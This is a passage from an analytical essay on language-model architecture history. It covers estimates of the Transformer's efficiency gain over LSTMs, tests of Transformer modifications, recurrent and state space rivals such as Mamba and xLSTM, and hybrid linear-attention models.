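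The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the amounts of computation typical in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

These figures are for a modern Transformer, so some of the advantage could come from refinements made after 2017. To check, the team built a "Retro Transformer" with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, much closer to the modern Transformer's 0.093 than to the LSTM's 0.067. On the rounded curves, the Retro Transformer would lead the LSTM by about 59 at the point where the modern one leads by 77. Most of the large-scale advantage therefore came with the original change of architecture.

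At small scale, it is less certain how much of the efficiency gain came from the change of architecture and how much from later refinements. In the fitted curves, the modern Transformer improves on the Retro version by a factor of 1.33, which leaves a factor of about 6 of the total 7.9 for the change of architecture. In individual training runs, the later refinements account for a factor of 2.7 out of a total of 5.9, which leaves only 2.2. A researcher who tried an early Transformer at this size could therefore have found it only about twice as efficient as an LSTM, and better tuning of the LSTM might have removed that advantage.

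The experiment also shows that adding up small gains from separate papers can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured each refinement by removing it alone from the modern Transformer. Multiplying these effects and the effect of the new architecture together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare removing one refinement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit.

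### How far to trust the slope

The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, compared with a difference of 0.026 between them. The choice of settings is a larger source of uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and concede that a thorough search for better settings at every size might give the LSTM a steeper curve. Researchers took several years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. Melis and colleagues had shown how much unequal tuning can distort a comparison, and in this one the Transformer benefited from those years of experience.

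Small errors in the slope produce large errors when the curves are extrapolated far. The team varied the difference between the exponents by a quarter in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. Their estimate of all the progress in training methods up to 2023, which is 3,360 in the main calculation, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Applying the same variation to the figure of 77 gives a range of roughly 40 to 140. Even the figure of 29 may rest partly on extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ operations, by the common rule of six operations per weight and token, and on the fitted curve an LSTM needs about eight times that to reach a loss of 4.4.

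Some features of the design may have favored the LSTM, and others the Transformer. The networks read passages of only 128 tokens, which limits how much distant text attention can use, so longer passages might have widened the gap. But training corrected the LSTM over only 32 tokens at a time, which limits what it can learn to remember. The LSTM also had only one layer. Two layers gave worse results at every size tested, but much larger recurrent networks, such as Google's translator, had many layers.

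The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tested also had no attention, although the best recurrent translators all used it by 2017. Chen and colleagues later built a recurrent translator with attention, RNMT+, that slightly outscored the big Transformer in French using twice the processor-hours. That factor of two is far smaller than the factor of 77 in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison. The two comparisons differ in task, size and hardware, so the factors aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a large part of the measured gain came from adding attention rather than from removing recurrence.

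Operation counts also don't measure speed. Recurrent networks such as RNMT+ use processors less efficiently than Transformers do, and developers pay for processor time, so the Transformer's cost advantage was larger than any compute-equivalent gain suggests.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 61 | French translation, against an LSTM system of 2014 |
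| Ho and colleagues | 7.2 | Published language models of the same date, size and data |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | About 10¹⁹ operations |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9 | Loss of 5.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 29 | Loss of 4.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 77 | Usual computation in 2017, extrapolated |

Gundlach and colleagues describe their estimate of 77 as slightly larger than earlier ones, and say that Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of 60 to the same change. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2. The 60 probably comes from a sentence in their paper about a different study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). That study found that a Transformer matched a 2014 translation system's score on French with 61 times less computation.

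That comparison spans three years, so the factor of 61 includes progress in recurrent translators over that time as well as the Transformer's contribution. With the misattribution corrected, the agreement in the literature looks weaker than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Their figure of 77 is more than ten times Ho and colleagues' central estimate and lies above its 95 per cent interval.

Gundlach and colleagues report the figure of 20 to 50 from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), and it fits their own curves well if the LSTM's computing budget is held fixed. On those curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ operations is 49 times less efficient than a Transformer. But to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁹ operations, an LSTM would need 222 times as many. When the gain depends on scale, two studies with the same curves can report numbers that differ by a factor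 of four, so any estimate should come with a statement of which model's budget is fixed.

Size explains much of the remaining difference between the figures. The 7.9 and 77 figures come from the same pair of curves, and the 7.2 figure comes from a method that nearly assumes a constant gain.

The share of the field's progress attributed to this single change also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of nine years' gains to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the computing budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations, where the switch from LSTMs brings a 352-fold gain, or 72 per cent of the gains they can account for. They conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture. This conclusion depends on extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, and it leaves out improvements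 in training data, which they did not test.

Their analysis also shows that whether an architecture appears to have stalled depends on the baseline, so any report that it has or has not should name one. Suppose that developers stop inventing anything in 2023 and only train the same kind of Transformer with more computation each year. Their methods would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the gap between the two architectures widens as computation grows, but would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

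### Whether the Transformer broke the trend

In a 2021 forum debate about how abruptly AI might advance, one participant did not count the Transformer as a sudden jump because its measured effect was not that big. Another replied that LSTMs stop improving at around 100 million weights, citing scaling curves from Kaplan and colleagues. On this view, spending $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 would have achieved little, and without the Transformer the field would have settled on small recurrent models.

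The first participant answered that researchers were working at about the size where LSTMs began to reach their limits, so they found the problem and the solution at about the same time. A sudden jump would happen only if a method had stopped producing gains long before and budgets had kept growing far beyond that point. The participant also doubted that anyone could know what would have happened otherwise, since attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs.

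The claim about 100 million weights is too strong in general, because Google's mixture-of-experts LSTM had up to 8.7 billion, though it used only a small fraction of them at a time. Gundlach and colleagues' networks were too small to test whether LSTMs stall. Their LSTM curve has a lower slope but no stall, and if LSTMs do stall at larger sizes, the extrapolated gains are too low. The doubt about the counterfactual seems justified, since RNMT+ showed that recurrent models could still be improved.

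The same debate produced estimates from the translation scores ranging from no speed-up to more than 300 times. The low estimates come from dividing each BLEU score by the computation used to achieve it. By this measure, the big Transformer matches the mixture-of-experts LSTM in German. In French, it does about six times better than Google's LSTM, and the small Transformer does about forty times better. But the measure also rates the small Transformer six times better than the big one, which translates more accurately, so it mostly favors small models. Another method starts with how much extra computation older systems needed to gain a BLEU point by combining several models. It then estimates how much computation they would have needed to catch up, which is about 5 times as much in German and 100 to 300 times as much in French. These figures are inflated because combining models uses computation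 inefficiently. Scores from a handful of systems with different designs can't determine the gain to within a factor of ten, and a scaling experiment is the better tool.

One participant said they would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computation. Every central estimate in the table exceeds four. But Ho and colleagues' interval starts at 3.3, and the comparison of individual small runs gave 2.2, so a small laboratory testing the Transformer in 2017 might not have found a gain of more than four times.

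The argument resumed in 2025 in the comments under *A Bear Case*, a forecast that no known way of improving AI will lead to artificial general intelligence. One commenter called the Transformer a clear case of discontinuous progress. Others replied that attention was three years older, that LSTMs also had scaling laws, and that a graph of perplexity over time shows no jump when Transformers arrive. One of them used data from the research group Epoch to estimate that the slope changed by less than a factor of two from the trend of the best LSTMs up to 2016.

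Ho and colleagues tested for such a change by allowing the rate of progress to differ before and after a cutoff, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was markedly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other cutoffs showed only slight differences. They do not regard this as strong evidence of a speed-up. With five cutoffs and few models from before 2017, one striking result could be chance. They also tried to measure progress among non-Transformers alone, which would have shown whether the incumbent was slowing down, but the data were too noisy.

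The scaling curves predict that the slope changes by a factor of less than two. Training budgets have grown about fourfold a year, according to figures cited by Ho and colleagues. At that pace, an LSTM's excess loss falls by 9 per cent a year and a Transformer's by 12 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer's slope is 1.4 times as steep as the LSTM's, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. The exponents of the same curves also imply a compute-equivalent gain in the hundreds at large budgets. A modest bend in the graph could therefore be consistent with an enormous saving in computation.

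The curves also predict a sudden drop in loss, which is harder to see in the historical results. At 10¹⁸ operations, replacing a plain LSTM with a Transformer lowers the loss by as much as three years of growth in computing budgets would. In translation, the Transformer's actual improvement equaled between 3.5 and 8 months of earlier progress. The most likely reason is that the best translation systems of early 2017 were not plain LSTMs and had already closed much of the gap between plain LSTMs and Transformers.

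One commenter guessed at a more general reason why performance can look continuous even when the design is new. A new technology often starts out worse than the old one, and people adopt it as soon as it becomes slightly better, so its first lead is small almost by definition. If this is common, a challenger's rate of improvement predicts how far it will eventually go better than the size of its first lead does.

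### What a forecaster could have measured in 2017

A forecaster with access to both architectures could have run most of this experiment in the second half of 2017. The final runs of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight processors, about as long as Vaswani and colleagues needed to train one large English-to-French model on the same number. But the forecaster would have had to choose the settings without later research on how to divide computing power between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues still got this division wrong in 2020, partly because their models were small, so the forecaster's scaling exponents would probably have been wrong too.

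The exponents, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, differ by far more than the error of the fit, and even if the gap were a quarter smaller, the Transformer's advantage would still grow with every increase in budget. Together with the rapid growth in training budgets, this would have supported a forecast that Transformers would take over wherever developers could afford to train large models, but not a forecast, to within a factor of ten, of how much computing power they would save at 10²² operations.

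The LSTM's curve alone could not have predicted that the Transformer would overtake it. The LSTM's excess loss falls by the same 14 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation throughout the measured range, with no sign of levelling off, and the curve would have looked the same if nobody had invented the Transformer. A prediction requires comparing the LSTM with a challenger, so this method could not have given any warning before the Transformer appeared in June 2017, but it could have predicted the general adoption that followed.

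Comparing slopes can also identify a challenger that still performs worse than the incumbent. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than the incumbent in small experiments and better in large ones. If the LSTM and Transformer curves had crossed at 10²⁰ operations instead of near 10¹³, the Transformer would have done worse in every test that most laboratories could afford in 2017, and its steeper curve would have been the only evidence in its favour.

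## Changes to the Transformer and its rivals, 2018 to 2024

By early 2021, research on the Transformer closely resembled research on recurrent networks in 2016. Researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the design, but the leading models used few of them, and a controlled test found that most brought no benefit. Several challengers matched the Transformer in tests at moderate size, but none had replaced it by the end of 2024, even though the history of recurrent networks would have suggested a replacement soon.

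### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues asked why the most widely used Transformers still looked so much like the original. They rebuilt the published modifications in a single codebase at Google and compared them with a standard Transformer of 223 million weights. Their main results cover 51 variants, including new activation functions (the simple functions inside the feed-forward layers), new kinds of normalisation, layers that share weights, and convolutions in place of attention.

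Nearly all the variants had about as many weights as the standard model or needed about as many operations. The team first trained each one to fill in missing passages in 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarising and answering factual questions from memory. Separate copies learned English-to-German translation from scratch. The training settings stayed the same throughout, except that a few variants used a different optimiser. To measure the effect of chance, the team repeated the first eighth of the training so that each variant had five runs. The standard model's loss had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across these runs.

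The standard Transformer finished with a loss of 1.838. Of the 51 variants, 15 finished lower, but only seven by more than 0.03. Four of the seven used a gated feed-forward layer, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another passes through. They lowered the loss by 0.035 to 0.049 without slowing training. The other three had two to five times as many weights but used only some of them for each token. The mixture of softmaxes, which had improved LSTMs, lowered the loss by 0.017 but made training almost 40 per cent slower. Replacing attention with convolutions worked badly. One version raised the loss to 2.047 and cut the German translation score from 26.6 BLEU to 17.0.

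Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for these results. They thought it unlikely that their codebase was too unusual, because one of the Transformer's inventors had written its Transformer code. They also thought it unlikely that their tasks were too unusual, because these covered most uses of the model. To check for programming errors, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. To test whether the variants needed different settings, they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. This lowered its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They favoured the fifth explanation, that modifications often do not carry over from one implementation or task to another. Several of the changes that did help had originated in the codebase they used for the test.

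The 2021 paper probably dismissed the role of settings too quickly. A fixed recipe developed for standard Transformers favours the standard Transformer, and 25 tuning attempts recovered more than half of the Universal Transformer's deficit. Melis and colleagues, who tuned each recurrent network separately before comparing them, had used about 1,500 trials for a single LSTM. The 2021 results show that most modifications did not help when added to an existing system without retuning. This is useful to a company deciding what to adopt, but it is weaker evidence about what the designs could achieve.

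A larger test later gave a similar result. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 changes proposed since 2020 on a model with 1.2 billion weights and scored them by average accuracy on 12 tasks. Six scored clearly above the standard model, but only two of these gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

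Even the other's advantage is less certain than it looks. This variant, a version of attention that sets small attention weights to zero, beat the standard model with a p-value of 0.0053, based on three runs on each side, but correcting for the 19 tests by multiplying raises that to 0.10. All seven promising variants that finished training at 3 billion parameters did beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues trained the standard model only once at that size, so one unlucky run could explain part of the gap, though small real gains are also possible.

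### What the recurrent precedent predicted in 2021

In 2015, two large searches found little benefit from new recurrent cells, and the Transformer appeared two years later. A forecaster who expected the same gap after the Google study of February 2021 would have predicted a successor by about early 2023. The study by Melis and colleagues came out a month after the Transformer, so a forecaster who used that study as the precedent would have suspected that the successor already existed and that nobody had noticed it yet.

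Neither prediction came true. Transformers took up a growing share of the training work on Google's AI chips, and at the end of 2024, almost four years after the study, no other architecture had replaced the Transformer in most leading language models. This case therefore belongs in the likelihood table's row for a plateau with no overtaking afterwards, which retrospective accounts leave out. It is only one case, but it covers the same technology and kind of evidence as the precedent.

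The plateau was also limited to gains from design changes at a fixed model size. Someone who measured progress by the best available system would have seen no plateau in 2021 and would have had no reason to predict a successor.

### How the ranking changes with size

A rival can look as good as the Transformer in a small test and fall behind in a large one. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion weights, all on the same web text and for the same number of steps. The table gives the loss of the standard Transformer and three alternatives. The Evolved Transformer, designed by a search program, combines attention with convolutions. The lightweight convolution network replaces attention with convolutions, and the Performer uses an approximation of attention that takes less computation.

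| Approximate weights | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| 220 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| 740 million | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | – |

At the smallest size, the convolutional network is 0.03 behind the Transformer, a gap that a researcher could easily attribute to imperfect tuning. At the largest, it is 0.26 behind. The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the Transformer at the smallest size but behind it at the largest. It also loses its lead on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where it is ahead 66.2 to 65.3 at the second size and behind 78.3 to 81.5 at the largest.

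Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to each architecture's results to measure how quickly it improved with more computation. The standard Transformer had the steepest line, even though other designs beat it at some sizes. The researchers advised against risking an expensive training run on a design that changes attention drastically.

A steep slope is a useful sign but can mislead, because an architecture that does well at small sizes has less room to improve. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a slope less than half the standard Transformer's. Yet in the second-largest configuration it reached a lower loss than the standard Transformer, 1.56 against 1.61, with a third fewer operations. The team also admitted that they had scaled up its largest version poorly. Ranking designs by slope alone would have ruled out mixtures of experts, which later became common in very large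 models such as the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3 of 2024.

### Cheaper attention

Most of the early rivals tried to avoid the cost of comparing every position with every other, which quadruples when a text doubles in length. Some variants let each position attend only to its neighbours and a few distant positions. The Funnel Transformer shortens the sequence as it passes up through the layers. In linear attention, the designers remove the softmax, so that the network can add each word to a running total instead of keeping all the keys and values:

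*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + φ(*k*ₜ) *v*ₜᵀ

Here *k* and *v* are the key and value at position *t*, and φ is a simple function applied to each key. To produce an output, the network multiplies φ(*q*ₜ), from the current query, by *S*ₜ and rescales the result. The table *S* stays the same size as the text gets longer, so each word takes the same amount of computation. The attention layer is in effect a recurrent network with *S* as its memory.

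The Performer belongs to this family. In the tests by Tay and colleagues, tripling its size from about 220 to 740 million weights lowered its loss by 2.7 per cent, while the Transformer's fell by 8.4 per cent. The Performer's SuperGLUE score fell from 53.4 to 52.4. The Funnel Transformer scaled better, but with 2.9 billion weights it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, against 81.5 for the standard Transformer.

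FlashAttention, a program released in 2022, made Transformers easier to run on long texts. It computes exact attention without storing the full table of scores, so its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square, but the lower memory use removed part of the reason for approximating attention.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

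From 2023, the strongest rivals were recurrent networks redesigned to avoid the slow training that had held LSTMs back. An LSTM has to process a text in order because its gates depend on the previous state. If the gates depend only on the current input, each step has the form *h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ, where the network can compute every *a* and *b* in advance. Two steps then combine into one:

*h*₂ = *a*₂*a*₁*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

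A processor can use a parallel scan to combine all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. With enough processing units, it can combine 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. Computer scientists had described this method by 1990.

*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) presented a recurrent language model built on an approximation of attention. Its memory holds a weighted average of past values, in which the weights of older words shrink at a constant rate regardless of the text. The network computes this average by dividing a running total of the weighted values by a running total of the weights.

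Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the text control what the memory keeps. Mamba is a state space model, a kind of recurrent network that updates its state and reads from it as follows:

*h*ₜ = *A h*ₜ₋₁ + *B x*ₜ, *y*ₜ = *C h*ₜ

In earlier models of this kind, *A*, *B* and *C* stayed the same at every step, which allowed fast training but prevented the network from filtering out unimportant words. Gu and Dao made *B*, *C* and the effective rate of forgetting depend on the current input. In a test of picking out and repeating certain symbols scattered among irrelevant ones, this raised accuracy from 18 to 97 per cent. The change also ruled out the fast training method earlier models had used, so Gu and Dao wrote a parallel scan that keeps the state in the processor's small, fast memory.

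They compared their models with RWKV and with Pythia, a family of Transformers. All three were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, although RWKV's developers used shorter passages. Accuracy is the average over several common-sense and reading tasks.

| Model | Architecture | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | Transformer | 6.73 | 59.1% |
| RWKV, 3 billion | Recurrent | 7.00 | 59.6% |
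| Mamba, 2.8 billion | State space | 6.22 | 63.3% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Transformer | 6.51 | 61.7% |
| RWKV, 7.4 billion | Recurrent | 6.31 | 62.5% |

RWKV was roughly level with Pythia, and Mamba beat a Pythia model more than twice its size. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. But Pythia used an older recipe, so this table alone doesn't show that a challenger overtook the Transformer in December 2023. Gu and Dao also trained Transformers with the best recipe they knew, and Mamba only matched these, in a comparison that stopped at 1.3 billion weights.

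The better recipe included a gated feed-forward layer and a simpler normalisation, two of the few changes that had helped in the Google study. Small improvements were supposed to be a sign that the Transformer would soon be replaced, but these had helped it keep level with its strongest rival.

A new form of the LSTM, called the extended LSTM or xLSTM, appeared in May 2024. *GatedxLSTM* (2025) describes it as using exponential functions in its gates and having two kinds of memory. One stores single numbers, as the LSTM did, and the other stores a matrix, which can hold more associations between keys and values. *xLSTM* (2024) compares the perplexity of several models on text from many websites. On one music site, the xLSTM with only matrix memories scored 13.1, against 13.3 for Mamba, 14.1 for a Llama-style Transformer and 15.1 for RWKV. A version with some of the older kind of memory as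 well scored 13.4. These comparisons come from the xLSTM's developers, who had more reason to tune it than to tune its competitors. The later uses that *GatedxLSTM* lists are specialised, such as modelling DNA and recognising facial expressions.

*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) goes further and simplifies the old networks. It removes the previous state from the gates of the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, along with the tanh functions that limited their output. The simplified gated recurrent unit needs only one line:

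*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*ₜ) × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ × *g*ₜ

The gate *z* and the new material *g* depend only on the current input, so the network can train with a parallel scan. Gu and Dao had shown that the simplest case of Mamba's memory follows almost the same formula. They name the QRNN, from 2016, as one of Mamba's closest predecessors. Merity, who later defended the LSTM with a single attention head, helped design the QRNN.

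A recurrent network that avoided the LSTM's slow training therefore existed before the Transformer. The LSTM trained slowly because of a particular choice of gates, and nearly all of the many variants that researchers tested in 2015 kept that choice. A forecaster in 2016 who thought faster training would decide the next architecture could reasonably have bet on the faster kind of recurrent network.

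### Why fixed-size memories fail at copying

These recurrent rivals must all compress the text into a memory of fixed size. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that this limits what such networks can copy. After reading a text, the network can copy it only from its current state. If the state can take *M* values, the network can give at most *M* different answers. There are *D*ᴸ possible strings of *L* symbols from an alphabet of *D*, so the chance of copying a random one correctly is at most *M* / *D*ᴸ. Once the string contains more bits than the state, the network must usually fail, however well it is trained.

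A Transformer keeps the keys and values of every word, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long strings. It finds an earlier occurrence of the last few symbols and outputs the symbol that followed them. Their trained Transformer seemed to match about five symbols, since it began to fail when sequences of five or more occurred twice. This method also explains why the 64-layer Transformer of 2018 failed to predict the first letter of a repeated invented name but then easily copied the rest of the first word.

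In practice, the recurrent networks failed long before they reached the theoretical limit. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But when trained to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and an LSTM did not learn the task. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed almost completely on slightly longer ones. The Transformers got worse more gradually, and one with a special way of encoding position copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

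The team then gave existing language models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia Transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Seventy random ten-digit phone numbers contain about 2,300 bits, which would fit in 73 stored values of 32 bits each, so limited storage capacity cannot explain Mamba's whole failure. The Mamba models had not learned to store this kind of detail, perhaps because ordinary text seldom requires it.

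A further test showed when a fixed memory is enough. The network had to find what followed a given phrase in a text. When the phrase came after the text, the network had to store the whole text, because any phrase in it might be the one given. Mamba did badly at this beyond the lengths it had trained on. When the phrase came first, the network did not need to store any of the text before the phrase appeared in it, and Mamba did as well as the best Transformer and better than the others. Jelassi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which LSTMs were better than Transformers at keeping track of a single changing value.

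This weakness had not shown up in perplexity scores. The Mamba models predicted text slightly better than Pythia models of the same size, but were much worse at looking up what they had just read. The two answered questions about short paragraphs equally well, but Mamba fell behind as the paragraphs got longer. People who give a model a contract or a program to work on need this kind of exact recall, so a company could reasonably have stayed with Transformers despite Mamba's better benchmark scores. Jelassi and colleagues recommended giving state space models some form of attention.

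Loss and accuracy can also diverge within the Transformer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax in attention with a function that scores each position separately, the loss rose by only 2.4 per cent, but average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. A forecaster who follows only language-modelling scores could therefore report that a new architecture has overtaken the old one when users would disagree.

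### Better at scale, or better supported

The Transformer may have survived because it was better at the model sizes that mattered, or because chips, software and training recipes had all developed around it. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) named the second possibility, that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is superior. Jones's view that a successor must be "crushingly" better also reflects the effort of switching, since even a rival that runs well must be enough of an improvement to justify replacing the tools and experience that companies already have.

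There is good evidence that software and hardware support mattered. Gu and Dao could not complete their comparison on long passages for RWKV and RetNet, another recurrent rival, because neither had an efficient enough implementation. Earlier state space models kept their parameters constant largely because that made them fast to train, so hardware limited their quality as well as their speed. Mamba became competitive only after its inventors wrote special code for it.

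Speed alone does not explain the results of Tay and colleagues, however, because some rivals ran faster than the Transformer and still predicted text worse. At about 220 million weights, the lightweight convolution network completed 12.8 training steps a second against the Transformer's 9.3, but had a much higher loss. At 740 million, the Performer was also faster than the Transformer, but its loss was 2.16 against the Transformer's 1.61. Poor settings could account for part of the gap, because the team based its set-up on an existing Transformer recipe.

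In a 2023 forum debate, one participant argued that so little work had gone into networks without attention that a reasonable scaling curve was already promising. The participant added that small flaws in a design can ruin the way it scales. Another replied that people had tried such networks but that failed attempts do not get published. If both are right, the published record is a poor guide to how much effort the alternatives have received.

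To separate the explanations, researchers would have to tune each architecture separately at several sizes, then compare them by operations and processor time. If a rival matches the Transformer for the same number of operations but takes more processor time, the likely causes are hardware and software, and better code or different chips should remove the gap. If the rival falls further behind as models grow, even with the same number of operations, the Transformer scales better. If the rival does better on both measures, passes tests of recall as well as perplexity, and companies still ignore it, switching costs are the best explanation.

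None of the rivals up to 2024 met this last condition in the comparisons described here. Mamba came closest, but it had only matched the quality of a modern Transformer, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and its failures at recall would occur on any chip. Switching costs may well have delayed its adoption, but even a company with no investment in Transformers would have had a good reason to choose one for work that depends on exact details from long documents.

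## Hybrid models that replace most attention layers

Jelassi and colleagues recommended giving state space models some attention so that they could look up exact details. Starting in 2025, several companies did this in very large models. Their hybrids keep full attention in a few layers and use a recurrent operation with a fixed-size memory in the rest. If this continues, attention, the Transformer's main component, will disappear a few layers at a time, and there may be no single date on which a new architecture overtakes the Transformer.

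Chen and colleagues had already combined recurrent and attention layers for translation in 2018, and Merity put one attention head in an LSTM in 2019. The largest hybrid of 2026 has over 50,000 times as many weights as Merity's network.

### A memory that corrects itself

Most of these hybrids use a refined form of linear attention. In the plain form, the network adds each word's key *k* and value *v* to a table *S* but never removes anything. Suppose a program sets a variable to 5 and later changes it to 7, and both lines produce the same key. The network then reads the sum, 12, instead of 7.

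The delta rule avoids this by reading the table before writing to it. Alibaba's Qwen team uses a version called Gated DeltaNet and sets out its steps in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026):

*S̃* = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁

*e*ₜ = *v*ₜ − *S̃*ᵀ *k*ₜ

*S*ₜ = *S̃* + *β*ₜ *k*ₜ *e*ₜᵀ

*y*ₜ = *S*ₜᵀ *q*ₜ

The network first multiplies the whole table by *α*. It then looks up the value stored under the current key and subtracts it from the new value to get the error *e*. It adds *β* times this error to the stored value, then reads the output *y* from the updated table. In the example, with *α* and *β* both equal to 1, the network finds 5, computes an error of 2 and stores 7. If *β* were 0.5, it would store 6.

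The numbers *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and do roughly the work of the LSTM's forget and input gates, but they depend only on the input. Combining the first three steps gives

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ (*I* − *β*ₜ *k*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ) *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ *k*ₜ *v*ₜᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is the form that lets a recurrent network train in parallel.

*Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the correction as one step of gradient descent, with *β* as the learning rate. On this reading, the layer does on a small scale what dynamic evaluation did for the mLSTM. The paper's own version, Kimi Delta Attention, replaces the single number *α* with a separate one for each dimension of the key, so part of the table can fade quickly while another part lasts. If all these numbers are equal, the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026)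 points out.

The table's size limits how much it can hold, however well the network manages it. In *Kimi Linear*, each head has a table of 128 × 128 numbers. Storing a value under one key leaves another key's value unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular, and there can be at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys of 128 numbers each. Texts of 100,000 words need far more, so *Kimi Linear* keeps some layers of full attention.

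### Memory and cost at a million tokens

When a model writes a new token, a full-attention head with vectors of 128 numbers needs about 256 multiplications for each earlier token. The four steps of the delta rule take about 65,000 multiplications for each new token, however long the text is. Full attention therefore needs fewer multiplications for about the first 256 tokens. At a million tokens, it needs almost 4,000 times as many.

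Memory use also depends on the length of the text. A hypothetical model might have 40 layers, 10 with full attention and 30 with linear attention, with 32 heads in each linear-attention layer. It stores each number in two bytes. Its full-attention layers work like those in *Kimi Linear*, which, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), compress a token's keys and values for all heads into one vector of 576 numbers.

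- One full-attention layer stores 576 × 2 = 1,152 bytes per token, or 1.15 gigabytes for a million tokens.
- One linear layer stores 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, about 1 megabyte, for a text of any length.

| Length of text | All 40 layers with full attention | Hybrid with 10 | Hybrid's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 46 MB | 43 MB | 93% |
| 100,000 tokens | 4.6 GB | 1.2 GB | 26% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 46.1 GB | 11.6 GB | 25% |

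*Kimi Linear* saves almost no memory on a short question but three quarters of it on a long document. Its memory use still grows with the length of the text. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists the model's computation per token and memory use during text generation as constant, but this is true only of its linear layers.

An earlier refinement of the Transformer saves more memory. Without it, each of 32 heads would store its own keys and values, and a layer would keep 8,192 numbers per token instead of 576, or 14 times as many. NVIDIA gets a similar saving in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) by letting 64 query heads share two sets of keys and values. Hybrids use these techniques in the attention layers they keep, so in this case refinements of the Transformer carried over to the architecture competing with it.

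### Three comparisons on equal data

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) made an early large comparison between a hybrid and a Transformer, both with 8 billion weights and trained on the same data. The hybrid uses Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba with fading memory but no delta rule. It has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 24 feed-forward layers and four attention layers, according to *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The two models were about equally accurate overall. The hybrid scored higher on seven of 15 tasks, came within a point on four and trailed by more on the other four.

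The Kimi Team made a stronger claim six months later, in October 2025. It trained three models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token. One used full attention throughout, and the other two were hybrids with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The Qwen team ran a similar experiment in 2026, training models with 25 billion weights, again with 3 billion active, on 480 billion tokens.

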